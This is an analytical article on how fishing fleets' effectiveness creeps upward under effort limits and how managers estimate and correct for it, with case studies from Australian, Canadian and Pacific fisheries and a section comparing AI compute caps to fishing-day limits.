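Scientists set some of these values in advance, partly in consultation with the industry, instead of estimating them by regression, because several technologies had spread too quickly for the model to separate their effects from changes in abundance. In tests from 2008 that Parker and colleagues discuss, fixing the values always produced a larger rise in fishing power than estimating them. Each device also keeps its full value forever in the model, but Parker and colleagues doubt that technology from three decades ago still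 contributes as much as it did. Both points suggest that the sixfold rise may be too high. Including the skill and information that the model leaves out would raise the estimate, and it is hard to say which effect is larger.

The index measures the gain per boat-day, so it also includes the effect of bigger boats and stronger engines. That suits a limit on boats or days, but it would have overstated the gain under the fishery's old hull and engine units, which already counted boat size and engine power. Under today's limit on headrope, a boat that tows more rope catches more per day without necessarily catching more per metre. A manager therefore cannot apply this index's 3.6% to the length of a net.

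Combined growth in the first two rows of the table also slowed, from about 3.4% a year between 1970 and 2008 to 2.5% a year between 2008 and 2021.

### Averages across many fisheries

Most fisheries have no such index, so their managers often borrow a rate from elsewhere. *Technological Development and Fisheries Management* (Eigaard, Marchal and colleagues, 2014) reviewed a range of studies and estimated that technology raises catchability by an average of 3.2% a year.

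Palomares and Pauly (2019), the researchers behind the University of British Columbia figure of about 2% a year, collected 51 estimates. Most lay between 2% and 4%. They also noticed that the longer a study lasted, the lower the rate it tended to find, and they fitted a formula to the pattern:

annual creep, in per cent = 13.8 × (length of study in years)^−0.511

For a ten-year study, 10^−0.511 is 0.308, so the formula gives 13.8 × 0.308, or about 4.3% a year. For a hundred-year study, 100^−0.511 is 0.095, and the rate is about 1.3% a year. Because the exponent is close to −0.5, a study four times as long should find about half the rate.

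| Length of study | Rate per year | Total gain over the period |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 4.3% | × 1.5 |
| 20 years | 3.0% | × 1.8 |
| 50 years | 1.9% | × 2.5 |
| 100 years | 1.3% | × 3.7 |

The equation describes a collection of studies, and it is not obvious that any single fleet follows it. The university's announcement therefore seems optimistic in presenting it as an easy way for managers to estimate creep precisely. If the equation described one fleet's history, that fleet would gain about 52% in fishing power in the first decade and only 19% in the second. But the first decade starts whenever someone begins measuring, so two scientists who began in 1990 and 2010 would get different rates for the same boats in the same year.

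### Why longer studies find lower rates

Palomares and Pauly's explanation is that researchers tend to publish an estimate when an effective new technology arrives and somebody needs to correct for it, which is when fishing power changes fastest. For example, if a whole fleet had installed GPS and plotters at once, a three-year study would have found a gain of 12%, or 3.8% a year. If nothing else had improved over the following seven years, a ten-year study would have found a gain of only 1.1% a year. On this view, the estimates from short studies are too high, and managers should expect a rate closer to those from long studies.

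Scherrer and Galbraith (2020), in *The risk of underestimating long-term fisheries creep*, replied that the estimates from long studies are too low. In Hoyle's summary, studies spanning many decades tend to leave out some kinds of progress, especially new equipment on existing boats and accumulated knowledge. The Japanese longline series is a small example of how this can happen, since 24 years without vessel effects lowered its average from 2.2% to 1.3%.

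Both explanations can be true, and the Northern Prawn Fishery offers some support for each. The final report of the GPS project for FRDC, an Australian body that funds fisheries research, cites an earlier estimate that longer headropes and stronger engines raised fishing power by 5% a year between 1979 and 1986. Owners were adding large new freezer trawlers in those years. Over the 51 years to 2021, the swept-area part of the index grew by only 2.1% a year. Palomares and Pauly's formula gives 5.1% for a study of seven years and 1.9% for one of 51, close to both figures. Missing upgrades are unlikely to explain the lower long-run figure, because the engineering model takes account of engines and nets on existing boats. Fishing power seems to have grown unusually fast in the late 1970s and early 1980s.

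But swept area is only part of the index. Including trawling hours, electronics and navigation raises the long-run rate from 2.1% to 3.6%, almost double what the formula predicts. A study of engines and nets alone would have missed that increase, much as Scherrer and Galbraith warn. This is one fishery, and the two estimates used different methods, so the comparison cannot settle the dispute.

The formula's shape also makes its figure for 100 years less convincing as a forecast. If short studies overestimate the rate and long ones get it about right, estimates should level off at the true rate as studies get longer. The formula's estimates instead keep falling towards zero, though this may only reflect the type of curve that Palomares and Pauly fitted.

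A computer model of the world's fisheries suggests a higher rate. Galbraith, Carozza and Bianchi (2017), in *A coupled human-Earth model perspective on long-term trends*, built the model and used it to investigate what could explain the growth of the catch during the twentieth century. In the model, plankton growth and water temperature determine how fast fish grow, and boats go wherever fishing is profitable. Growing catchability could reproduce the long rise in catches, but changes in the price of fish or the cost of fishing could not. Galbraith and his colleagues tried having catchability grow by 2%, 5% and 8% a year, and 5% best matched the increase in catches between 1950 and 1996.

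Over 50 years, those three rates multiply catchability by about 2.7, 11 and 47. With differences this large, it is fairly easy to tell that 5% fits the model better than 2% or 8%. The result is weaker evidence about whether the best rate would be 4% or 6%. The model also assumes that anyone may fish anywhere, which was roughly true of much of the world for most of the century, and it leaves out the extra cost of fishing far from port. Fish stocks in the model keep declining quickly after 1990, whereas the estimated real decline slows, possibly because management improved.

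The 5% also includes more than the gains within a single fleet. Hoyle points out that part of it comes from efficient fishing methods replacing less efficient ones. If trawlers displace handlines, the world's fishing becomes more effective even if no trawler improves. A manager who licenses only trawlers would not see that part of the gain. So the hindcast supports Scherrer and Galbraith's worry that long-term rates can be high, but it does not directly test studies that follow one fleet.

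The choice matters a lot for a limit that is meant to last. Over 30 years, Palomares and Pauly's formula implies that each unit of effort becomes about twice as effective, while 5% a year makes it more than four times as effective. *Regulation strength and technology creep play key roles in global long-term projections* (Scherrer and Galbraith, 2020) uses the 5% rate to project to 2100. Where regulation is weak, its model shows a period of stable catches and good profits while fish stocks keep declining.

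### Using a range of rates

Hoyle recommends that scientists test a range of rates from low to high and treat zero as rarely plausible. A rate of zero would imply that a 1970s longliner using 1970s methods could match the catch rates of a modern vessel today. One study did find almost no technical innovation in the Dutch herring fisheries for more than 300 years, but the law had prohibited it.

For tropical tuna caught by longline, Hoyle proposes testing increases in fishing power of 0.5% to 1.5% a year from vessel replacement, where the analysis has not already accounted for it, and another 0.5% to 1.5% from everything else. When both apply, the total is 1% to 3%. For purse seiners that fish around floating objects, Hoyle proposes rates of 1.5%, 2%, 4.35% and 4.85%, which come from adding the allowance for longline creep to Kolody's two estimates. The gap between 2% and 4.35% reflects the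 difference between those estimates. Hoyle describes all of these figures as preliminary.

Even the low end of the range can change the advice managers receive. A 2022 assessment of bigeye tuna in the Indian Ocean estimated the stock at 27% of its unfished level, assuming no creep. Assuming creep of 1% a year in the longline data lowered the estimate to 17%.

Scientists have been slow to adopt such rates. The body that manages southern bluefin tuna has assumed 0.5% a year since at least 2005, but many other tuna assessments still include no creep. When scientists assessed Indian Ocean skipjack in 2020, they could not agree on whether purse seiners had become more effective since 1995, so they ran the model with creep of 0% and of 1.25%, the lowest rate Kolody had found.

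## Checking whether the limit itself speeds the gain

A measured rate of creep, such as the 3.6% a year in the Northern Prawn Fishery, can include two kinds of gain. GPS would have reached trawlers under almost any rules, because boats all over the world were buying it. Other gains come from input substitution, which owners would not have pursued without the limit.

Regulators have practical reasons to separate the gains that a limit provokes from those that would happen anyway. If limits provoke substitution, a rate of creep measured in an unrestricted fishery will be too low for a restricted one, and each cut that managers make to offset creep may cause more of it. Substitution may also slow while new technology keeps arriving, because an owner who has already filled a small hull with the best available equipment has little left to substitute.

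### Why a limit makes efficiency more valuable

Suppose a boat fishes 100 days a year, and each day costs its owner 20,000 dollars in fuel, wages and wear. A device that raises the catch per day by 5% adds as much catch as five extra days would, so it is worth up to 100,000 dollars a year. Now suppose the government limits fishing days, and permits sell for 10,000 dollars a day. Five extra days would then cost 150,000 dollars, so the device is worth 50% more, and some equipment that wasn't worth buying before now pays for itself.

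*Towards a Predictive Model for the Economic Regulation of Commercial Fisheries* concludes that, in general, limiting entry distorts the mix of inputs unless the regulator controls them all. How much this matters depends on how easily one input can replace another. In *Input Controls in a Fishery*, Dupont (1990) describes how two economists writing in 1979 disagreed about this. Crutchfield thought that fishing needs its inputs in nearly fixed proportions, in which case limiting one limits the rest. Scott thought that fishers had plenty of room to substitute.

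### Salmon boats in British Columbia

British Columbia's salmon fishery looks like a good example of Scott's view. The Canadian government limited the number of boats from 1969, issuing about 5,800 licences, and limited each boat's tonnage from 1971. Reimer's *Multiple Margins of Fishing Behavior* lists the limits that followed, first on boat length, then on gear types, then on combining licences. Each one blocked a way to expand that the earlier rules had allowed.

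This sequence shows that officials kept finding substitution, but not how much of it there was. Dupont tried to measure it with a survey of 245 boats from the 1982 season. The usual measures of substitution assume that owners can choose all their inputs freely, which is not true of a boat with a tonnage limit. Dupont therefore used a different measure, the elasticity of intensity:

elasticity of intensity = (% change in an unrestricted input) / (% change in the restricted input)

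A negative number means the two inputs are substitutes, so a boat with less tonnage uses more of the other input, while a positive number means such a boat uses less of both.

The distinction can change the answer a lot. Another economist had found that in an unregulated trawl fishery in New England, a 1% rise in the price of capital (the boat and its equipment) raised the use of fuel by 2.1% and cut the use of capital by 2.8%. Owners therefore used only about 0.75% more fuel for each 1% of capital they gave up, so substitution was harder than the 2.1% figure alone suggests.

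For British Columbia's purse seiners, the elasticity between tonnage and gear was −0.43. A 10% cut in tonnage would therefore lead an owner to use about 4% more gear, which is far from complete substitution, and about 3% less fuel. Dupont also counts labour as a substitute, but that estimate is −0.01 with a standard error of 0.03, so it could easily be zero. Trollers, which tow baited lines, gave similar results to seiners. Boats that used gillnets, with or without trolling lines, showed no sign of substitution, since with less tonnage they would use less of every other input too.

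Still, the limit failed for the seiners, which made up only 8% of the fleet but landed 38% of the fish. Dupont suggests that regulators estimate these elasticities before choosing which input to limit, and pick one that has few substitutes.

*Rent Dissipation in Restricted Access Fisheries* (Dupont 1989) also estimated the cost of substitution. Letting the surveyed boats choose their own tonnage would have raised their combined annual profit from about $1.1 million to $4.4 million. But the fishery lost far more from having too many boats and the wrong mix of types. Removing the surplus boats, about 22% of the fleet, would have turned the whole fishery's annual loss of $38.7 million into a profit of $14.1 million.

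The tonnage limit may not have been very tight, which would help explain why substitution was modest. The average seiner measured 23.9 tons, slightly more than the 21.5 tons that Dupont calculated as most profitable. Trollers would have been more profitable at more than twice their actual size, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out that boats of every type were already at their most profitable size. A tighter limit might have led to more substitution. Dupont's estimates also cover only the profit lost in a single season, so they do not measure how quickly fishing power grew.

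### Rock lobster before and after catch quotas

A better test would follow one fishery as its limit on effort ended. Western Australia's rock lobster fishery comes close to providing this test. Its fishers use baited pots, and the state limited their effort through tradable rights until 2009, then switched to catch quotas in 2010.

de Lestang, Penn and Caputi (2018), in *Changes in fishing effort efficiency under effort and quota management systems*, measured efficiency on both sides of the switch. Since 1994, scientists had surveyed the breeding stock at six offshore locations independently of the fleet. De Lestang and his colleagues compared the survey's catch rates with those of commercial fishers on adjacent grounds.

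In the deep-water breeding areas, efficiency rose by 2.7% to 3.6% a year while effort limits were in force. At those rates, each unit of effort has 1.5 to 1.7 times as much effect after 15 years. Efficiency fell by around 30% when quotas began, enough to cancel 10 to 13 years of those gains.

Efficiency fell suddenly even though fishers still had their electronics and still knew where lobsters live. This suggests that much of the efficiency depended on how crews chose to fish, and that those choices depended on the rules. Under a limit on pots, a skipper gains by catching as much as possible with each one. Under a catch quota, the total catch is fixed, so the skipper gains by spending less to catch it or selling it for more. A fuller pot then helps only if it lowers costs or raises the price.

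This is suggestive, but it does not mean that the effort limit caused a 30% gain, because quotas also change incentives. If a skipper under a quota starts fishing closer to port to save fuel, or on days when prices are high, efficiency may fall below what it would have been without any limit.

The fishery was also changing in other large ways. *Maximum economic yield of the western rock lobster fishery of Western Australia* (Caputi, de Lestang and colleagues, 2015) describes an unprecedented run of years, from 2006/07 to 2012/13, in which few young lobsters settled on the coast. Lobsters reach the fishery three to four years after settling, so managers cut fishing effort by about 70% before the shortage reached the fishery. *Assessing the effects of moving to maximum economic yield effort level* (Reid, Caputi and colleagues, 2013) reports that by 2009/10 the fleet had 36% fewer vessels than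 two years earlier.

It is unclear whether these changes raised or lowered efficiency. If the weakest operators left first, the average skill of the remaining fleet should have risen, which makes the fall in efficiency more striking. But the boats that stayed had much less competition. FRDC reports that the catch rose from one kilogram per pot lift to two or three, and a crew doing that well has less reason to search for the best ground. The survey corrects for the increase in lobsters, but not for crews searching less hard. No similar fishery kept its effort limits, so there is nothing to compare this one with.

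Efficiency also grew less in the shallower waters around the Abrolhos Islands than in deep water, even under effort limits. If the limit alone explained the gain, it should have been similar in both areas. The difference may be because sounders and satellite positioning help more in deep water, where good ground is harder to find. Part of the deep-water gain would then be ordinary technological progress.

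The annual rate of efficiency growth after 2010 would help to settle the matter. If growth had resumed at about 3% a year, the switch to quotas would look like a one-off change in behaviour on top of steady progress. But de Lestang and colleagues had too few years of data under quotas to estimate that rate reliably.

### Tuna boats that pay by the day

In the western and central Pacific, owners of purse seiners pay for each day they fish, so they have a reason to catch more per day. Most of this fishing takes place in the waters of the Parties to the Nauru Agreement (PNA), a group of island countries that introduced the Vessel Day Scheme in 2007 and 2008. The scheme sets a total number of fishing days each year and divides them among the members and Tokelau by an agreed formula. Each sells its days to fishing companies, including foreign ones, at or above a minimum price.

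A vessel day includes time spent searching, even if the crew never sets the net. Most days that a boat spends in a member's waters count at first, but the owner can claim some back by showing that the boat was not fishing. Owners of larger boats pay more per day.

The scheme's rules require a yearly briefing on effort creep. *Examining Indicators of Effort Creep in the WCPO Purse Seine Fishery* (Hamer and Teears, 2026) gives the latest results, for the years up to 2024.

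| Indicator | Yearly trend in PNA waters since 2007 or 2008 | Yearly trend in other waters |
|---|---|---|
| Sets of the net per day | 0% | +1% |
| Tuna caught per set | 0% | 0% |
| Tuna caught per day | 0% | +1% |
| Share of the skipjack stock caught per day | 0% | +1% |

Boats in PNA waters have consistently averaged just under one set a day. Boats outside those waters also show little creep, but they are not a true comparison group because they face limits on catch or effort too.

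Probably the most important period of creep in this fishery was largely over by the time owners had to buy their days. From 1990 to about 2007, the catch per set rose steadily for sets around floating objects, which attract tuna, but not for sets on free-swimming schools. Over those years, crews stopped relying mainly on drifting logs and began to release their own rafts, called drifting fish-aggregating devices (FADs), with buoys that report their position by satellite.

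Hamer and Teears call the flat trend since then surprising, partly because skippers rate buoys with echosounders as the most important technology for FAD fishing. These buoys may mostly save fuel and travelling time without adding to the catch. Boats also rarely manage more than one FAD set a day, because crews usually make them early in the morning, when the tuna are near the surface.

The scheme's design may also have prevented some kinds of substitution. The higher charge for larger boats discourages owners from using a bigger boat to catch more per day. And a FAD is no use to owners once it drifts into the waters of a country where they have not bought days, even if there are plenty of tuna under it. FADs now account for around 80% of the purse seine catch in the Atlantic and Indian Oceans, compared with about half in this fishery. This is consistent with Pacific rules having held back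 a technology that spread elsewhere, but the scheme arrived alongside seasonal bans on FAD fishing and limits on fishing on the high seas, and any of these could have been responsible.

### How creep could still be hidden

Flat catch rates can also mean that creep is offsetting a decline in the stock. To check for this, Hamer and Teears divide the average catch per day by the estimated size of the skipjack stock. The result, in the last row of the table, is only as reliable as that estimate. The previous year's edition of the paper (Hamer and Teears 2025) found that this ratio was rising by about 2% a year both inside and outside PNA waters, using a 2022 assessment in which the stock had declined since about 2010. When a new assessment in 2025 found a stable stock, the apparent creep inside PNA waters disappeared, although the boats had not changed.

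Counting fishing days has also been a problem. From around 2010, crews increasingly recorded time that should have counted as searching under transit, meaning travel that does not count as fishing. Vidal, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of activities within the purse seine fishery through time*, compared crews' logs with those of independent observers on board. Crews had not logged 7% to 15% of the observers' fishing days as fishing. Treating some of the transit as searching would increase the total number of fishing days by 2% to 6%.

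Some of this may be an honest disagreement about what counts as fishing. A crew that follows a buoy's signal straight to a raft is not searching in the traditional sense, but the scheme counts the trip as fishing. If fishing days are missing from the logs, the catch per recorded day is too high, which can be mistaken for better fishing. Like Vidal and colleagues, Hamer and Teears estimate fishing days from satellite tracking instead of logs. They class a boat as fishing or searching when it moves at less than nine knots. The method is crude, but it doesn't depend on which codes skippers write in their logbooks.

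The most recent year, 2024, also gives some reason for caution. The number of sets on free-swimming schools in PNA waters rose from about 19,800 to 31,400, and the proportion of days with more than one set was the highest on record. Many such sets catch nothing, and one year is not enough to establish a trend. But free-school sets can happen at any time of day, so an owner who wanted to get more from a day would have room to add them.

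### An earlier study that found creep

In *Shooting fish in a barrel?*, Tidd, Brouwer and Pilling (2017) studied Japanese, Korean, Taiwanese and American purse seiners in PNA waters from 1993 to 2012. They found that catchability rose for both skipjack and yellowfin tuna, with the largest increase for skipjack caught around floating objects. These results seem at first to contradict the flat indicators.

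Most of those 20 years came before the day limits, so much of the increase probably came from the same FAD boom that Hamer and Teears describe. Tidd and his colleagues also found that fishing around floating objects used to be concentrated in patches, probably because logs collect where currents meet. It later became more scattered and covered a larger area, as would happen if crews were following signals from their buoys. This change looks more like an effect of new technology than a response to the day limits.

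One of their findings does suggest that a restriction caused a gain. Managers had banned FAD fishing, the easiest method, for part of each year. Tidd and colleagues argue that the ban forced skippers to get better at the next best method, catching free-swimming schools, and they think this explains a recent rise in catchability for yellowfin. But their catchability estimates come from the same models that estimate the size of the stock, so an error in one can produce an error in the other.

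These fisheries do not support adding a fixed allowance for substitution. Salmon seiners made up for some of the tonnage they were denied by using other inputs, and lobster fishers probably worked their pots harder because pots were limited. Tuna boats had a strong incentive to get more out of each fishing day, but there is little sign that they did. The response seems to depend on whether a cheap substitute is available and whether the rules also count it against the limit.

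### Whether scarce compute speeds up AI research

A cap on AI compute could provoke substitution for the same reason as a limit on fishing days. When a developer can't buy more compute, a method that gets more out of each operation becomes more valuable. A cap also changes which methods researchers look for. Researchers who expect twice as much compute next year want methods that work well at a larger scale, and may ignore a trick that only helps at today's scale, even though it would be worth finding under a cap.

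A good reply is that developers already gain a great deal from efficiency, since a method that halves the compute needed for a model also lets them train a better one with the compute they have. It's not obvious why they would leave large gains undiscovered until a regulator forced them to look. Efficiency research also uses compute, because researchers have to train models to find out which ideas work. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that most of what OpenAI spent on compute for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than the final training of models it released.

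Chinese developers offer the nearest thing to a test, because US export controls have limited the chips they can buy. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800 chips, which Nvidia had slowed down for the Chinese market. V3 consists of many smaller networks, called experts, and sends each fragment of text to only a few of them, so the chips must constantly exchange data, which the H800 does slowly. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) describes how the company's engineers worked around this, for instance by sending each fragment to experts on no more than four machines. They also set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage communication.

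This is a clear case of input substitution. The rule made data exchange scarce, so DeepSeek replaced some of it with clever software and some with arithmetic capacity. The substitution took up those 20 units, which could otherwise have been training the model.

The overall saving looks large. A common approximation for training compute is six operations for each active parameter (one of the model's internal numbers) and each fragment of text. V3 used 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion fragments:

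6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Meta, which could buy unrestricted chips, had used about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for its largest Llama 3.1 model five months earlier. V3, trained with less than a tenth of that compute, matched or beat the Llama model on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests.

But Meta had chosen a simpler design without experts because it was easier to train reliably, so part of the gap reflects Meta's caution. Dario Amodei, head of the American developer Anthropic, argued in January 2025 that V3 was roughly what the normal trend in efficiency would predict. Amodei supports export controls and has a commercial interest in the matter, but his objection is fair. Evidence that scarcity sped up progress would have to show that DeepSeek was ahead of the trend, and a comparison with a single American model can't establish that.

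Chinese developers have also described how scarcity holds them back. In its paper on a later model, V3.2, DeepSeek (2025) acknowledged that the model had less world knowledge than leading closed models because it was trained with less compute, and said it planned to use more in future. Justin Lin, who led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that OpenAI could devote huge amounts of compute to next-generation research, while serving customers took up most of his own team's compute. His account implies that when compute is short, developers cut back on experiments first.

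How much that slows progress depends on how large the experiments need to be. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimated the compute used to develop each of 36 innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would still have been possible if no project could use more compute than it took to train GPT-2, a small model from 2019, or more than eight modern chips. The paper concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

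That count gives minor and major improvements equal weight. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the efficiency gain it can explain to the switch from older designs to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Google's researchers trained the original large version in three and a half days on eight chips, so even a strict cap would probably have allowed its invention. But the transformer's advantage grows with scale, so developers limited to small models would have gained less from it and might have taken longer to see how much it mattered.

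Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, asked whether AI laboratories can make up for a shortage of one input with another, much as Dupont asked about salmon boats. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily researchers' work can replace compute. They found that it can under one version of their model. Under a second version, which assumes that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models, they found that the two are complements, so more researchers cannot make up for a lack of compute. They could not determine from the data which version is correct.

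The effect of a cap therefore depends on its form. A cap on the size of each training run would make efficiency more valuable while letting developers run as many smaller experiments as they could afford, so there is little reason to expect progress to slow and some reason to expect it to speed up. A cap on a developer's total compute would restrict the experiments too. It would restrict research even more if AI systems were doing much of the work, because they would also run on the limited compute.

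## Writing a correction into the rules

Once managers have an estimate of creep, they can make a creep correction, reducing the limit on effort so that the fleet does the same amount of fishing in fewer but more effective days. The calculation is easy, but the rules have to settle who loses fishing days, how many and when. The Australian state of Queensland began correcting for creep by law in 2001, and by the second year its trawler owners were giving up less effort than the law required.

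### How fast the limit has to fall

If each unit of effort gains a fraction g in effectiveness every year, the limit that keeps effective effort constant after t years is

E0 / (1 + g)^t

where E0 is the original limit. A limit of 100 days would have to shrink as follows.

| Yearly gain | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 days | 91 days | 82 days |
| 3% | 86 days | 74 days | 55 days |
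| 5% | 78 days | 61 days | 38 days |

Strictly, the cut that offsets a yearly gain of g is g / (1 + g), which is 2.9% for a gain of 3%. Cutting by 3% does no harm at rates this low, but the difference matters when gains are large. If each unit became twice as effective in a year, the right cut would be 50%, and matching the gain with a 100% cut would end fishing.

The longer managers wait to correct the limit, the larger the cut they need. If they leave it alone for five years while creep runs at 3% a year, effective effort ends up 16% too high, and reversing that takes a 14% cut. After ten years the excess is 34% and the cut is 26%. Most owners could probably cope with losing 3% of their days each year, but losing a quarter of them at once would put some owners out of business, which gives managers a reason to put off the cut again. A late cut also doesn't bring back the extra fish the fleet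 has already caught. Managers who review the limit only every five years could set it about 7% low at the start, which would make effective effort roughly right on average.

The other way to go wrong is to use the wrong rate. If managers correct for a rate a when the true rate is g, effective effort after t years is

((1 + g) / (1 + a))^t

times what they intended. Correcting for 1% when the truth is 3% leaves it 22% too high after ten years. The opposite mistake leaves it 18% too low. That costs fishers income, but managers can hand days back when they find out, whereas a depleted stock may take many years to recover. This is a reason to assume a fairly high rate when a stock is in poor condition, although a fleet that barely breaks even may not survive long enough to get its days back.

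### Queensland's effort units

Trawlers on Queensland's east coast catch prawns, scallops, squid and bugs (a kind of flat lobster). About 70% of the fishing takes place inside the Great Barrier Reef World Heritage Area, so Australia's national government joined the negotiations over how to limit it. A task force for the ministers responsible for the reef wanted to cap fishing effort at its 1996 level and cut it by 15% over three years, with another 10% to follow if that was not enough. Queensland refused because it thought this would ruin some boat owners.

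The Queensland Government's *ECTF General Effort Review 2004* (2004) describes the compromise, which started from the 1996 level of about 108,000 fishing days. The industry gave up 5% of them, and a government-funded buy-back aimed to remove another 10%. After that, owners would surrender some of their effort every year to offset creep.

The fishery measures effort in units, and bigger boats use more of them for each day at sea. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, calculated how many each boat should use by comparing the catch rates of different boats. A boat with 30 hull units, a measure of the volume below deck, uses 33 effort units a day. A boat with 70 hull units, the largest size allowed, uses 62. An owner with 3,300 effort units can fish for 100 days with the smaller boat or 53 days with the larger one.

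This corrected for most of the creep that comes from replacing small boats with large ones, but not for the creep from engines, nets and electronics. The surrender rules were supposed to correct for the rest. The Office of the Queensland Parliamentary Counsel's *Fisheries (East Coast Trawl) Management Plan 1999* (2003) contains those rules as they stood in December 2003.

| Event | Effort units the owner surrendered |
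|---|---|
| A licence changes hands | 5% of the units that go with it |
| Units move to another licence | 10% of the units traded |
| An owner replaces a boat or changes its hull size | A set number that depends on the size of the new boat |

The last charge ranged from 67 units to 2,931. The average licence would have had about 5,100 units at the 1996 level of effort, so the top charge was more than half of a typical holding. The state waived the rules in some hardship cases, such as bankruptcy or the loss of a boat at sea.

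The designers expected these rules to remove 3% of all units each year. The law required the number of units to fall by only 1% a year after the first year. It also set limits to protect owners from steep cuts, such as a fall of 6% or more in a single year after the second. If the number fell too slowly or too quickly, the only consequence was a review, and the targets did not oblige anyone to make up the difference.

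### Why owners surrendered so little

The rules came close to the 3% target only in the first year and fell short of the legal minimum in the next two. The last row of the table divides each year's total by the 3.11 million units remaining at the end of 2003.

| Source of surrendered units | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading of units | 35,000 | 10,500 | 9,700 |
| Transfers of licences | 7,000 | 9,000 | 8,000 |
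| Replacement of boats | 17,000 | 2,500 | 9,000 |
| Total | 59,000 | 22,000 | 26,700 |
| Share of all units | 1.9% | 0.7% | 0.9% |

(The Queensland Government also puts surrenders in 2001 at slightly more than 3%, which these three sources cannot explain on their own.)

The target required an implausible amount of trading. With a charge of 10%, trading alone would remove 3% of the units each year only if owners traded 30% of them. They traded roughly 11% in 2001 and 3% in 2003. Much of the early trading was a one-off adjustment to the new system, as owners who wanted to leave sold their units and those who wanted to stay bought what they needed. After that, the remaining owners had little reason to trade, and the number of trades fell from 200 in 2001 to 73 in 2003.

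Officials had expected most surrenders to come from owners replacing their boats. But they made that forecast before the buy-back of late 2000, which removed 99 licences. Many of the boats on those licences were probably old and due for replacement, so the buy-back had removed units that officials expected owners to surrender later.

The charges probably discouraged people as well. The Queensland evidence is only anecdotal and comes from industry representatives, who had an interest in saying so. But the Northern Prawn Fishery's old rule that owners forfeit an extra licence for each new boat seems to have had the same effect. Jarrett reports that owners gave up only 18 licences under it between 1987 and 1992.

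A more basic problem was that the owners who lost units were not necessarily the ones whose boats had improved. An owner could buy new nets and navigation equipment without surrendering any units, while an owner who sold a few units to a neighbour lost 10% of them, even if neither boat caught any more than before. The deduction also applied to temporary transfers, so it discouraged owners from leasing out units they did not need that season. Every licence also came with four "steaming days" a year, which did not count as effort units even though it was legal to fish on them.

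### From 3% to 1%

The 3% was extrapolated from the Northern Prawn Fishery. When Queensland's scientists analysed their own fleet, they found creep of about 0.2% to 1.6% a year in different parts of the fishery between 1989 and 1999, and about 1% a year overall. The 3% may have been too high partly because it included the effect of bigger boats, which was already counted in Queensland's units.

Lowering the assumed rate of creep from 3% to 1% a year turned a missed target into a met one. By the end of 2003, the agreement required a total reduction of 22.4% from the 1996 level at the 3% rate, but only 17.5% at the 1% rate. The actual reduction was 19.4%. Three quarters of that came from the industry's initial 5% and the buy-back, so the total is weak evidence of whether the surrender rules worked.

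The 1% figure described the 1990s, so it could not reflect any effect the new limits had on how owners invested. The Queensland Government recommended using it but also wanted an updated figure.

Owners also had unused effort in 2003, when they used 84% of their units, since bad weather, repairs and other fisheries always keep some boats from trawling. With cuts of 3% a year, the total would have taken between five and six years to shrink to what the fleet used in 2003, or 17 years with cuts of 1%. A creep correction can therefore run for years before it reduces fishing, though removing unused units is still worthwhile because an active owner could otherwise buy them and fish more.

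### A simpler cut on the Great Barrier Reef

The same plan contained a second, much simpler correction. The national government had worried that boats would move into the World Heritage Area to make up for effort removed elsewhere, so a separate cap limited the effort units that the whole fleet could use there each year. Steaming days also counted toward this cap. If the fleet reached the cap, the area would close.

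The cap fell by 3% in 2002 and again in 2003. Neither cut required anyone to sell a licence or replace a boat. The cuts then stopped because the written agreements covered only the first three years. The state kept the 2003 cap for 2004 while it finished its review.

This success has limited significance. The fleet used around 90% of the cap in 2002 and 2003 and never reached it, so the cuts did not force anyone to stop fishing. Owners might have resisted harder if the cuts had done so.

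### What Queensland did next

The 2004 review proposed to keep correcting for creep, but at 1% a year for both the fishery and the reef cap. It called for a new way of removing units that would let owners replace boats and trade or lease units freely. Officials planned to design this in 2005, possibly with a yearly check on creep that could raise the number of units as well as lower it. Eventually, they hoped to use scientific assessments to set effort for each stock.

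The state removed the old correction without an obvious replacement, at least in the plan itself. The Office of the Queensland Parliamentary Counsel's *Fisheries (East Coast Trawl) Management Plan 1999* (2009), a later version of the same law, no longer contains the 5% and 10% surrender rules. A 2008 amendment had also removed the schedule of yearly targets. Effort units remained and continued to limit how much each boat could fish.

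Both versions contain a rule that could have done the job. If the state ended up granting more than 102,929 fishing days in total, every licence would lose the same share of its units:

units cancelled = units held × (excess days / total days)

For example, if the total came to 105,000 days, each owner would lose about 2% of their days. The rule was meant to fix mistakes in the initial allocation. A drafter could have turned it into a correction for creep just by making the 102,929-day limit fall by 1% a year.

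### Buying boats out of the Northern Prawn Fishery

Fisheries can also remove effort by buying it back. The Northern Prawn Fishery began buying back its hull and engine units in 1985, using a government grant of 3 million Australian dollars and levies on the owners. Scientists soon found that brown tiger prawns were in serious decline and recommended cutting effort by 25%. In 1987 the fishery set a target of 70,000 units by 1990, down from about 117,000, but it still had about 96,000 in 1990.

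The next target was 50,000 by the start of the 1993 season. This time the government provided a $5 million grant and guaranteed a $40 million loan, which the industry had to repay. In return, the government wanted certainty that the target would be met, so everyone agreed to a compulsory surrender if the buy-back fell short.

That threat made the buy-back less effective. Owners who expected to lose a large share of their units in 1993 had good reason to buy spare ones first, so open-market prices rose well above what the scheme offered.

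| Year | Buy-back price per unit (A$) | Market price per unit (A$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 250–425 | 250–300 |
| 1988 | 450 | 600 |
| 1990 | 450–950 | 1,200–1,300 |
| 1992 | 450–950 | 2,000–2,300 |

(The higher buy-back price in 1990 and 1992 was for owners who gave up their licence too.)

The scheme bought 27,863 units between 1990 and 1992, but few of them in the last two years. On 1 April 1993 the government cancelled 30.76% of the remaining active units. The fishery's total fell by a smaller percentage, from about 68,800 to 53,844, partly because the cut exempted the extra units that small boats had received in 1984. The number of active boats fell from 171 to 124.

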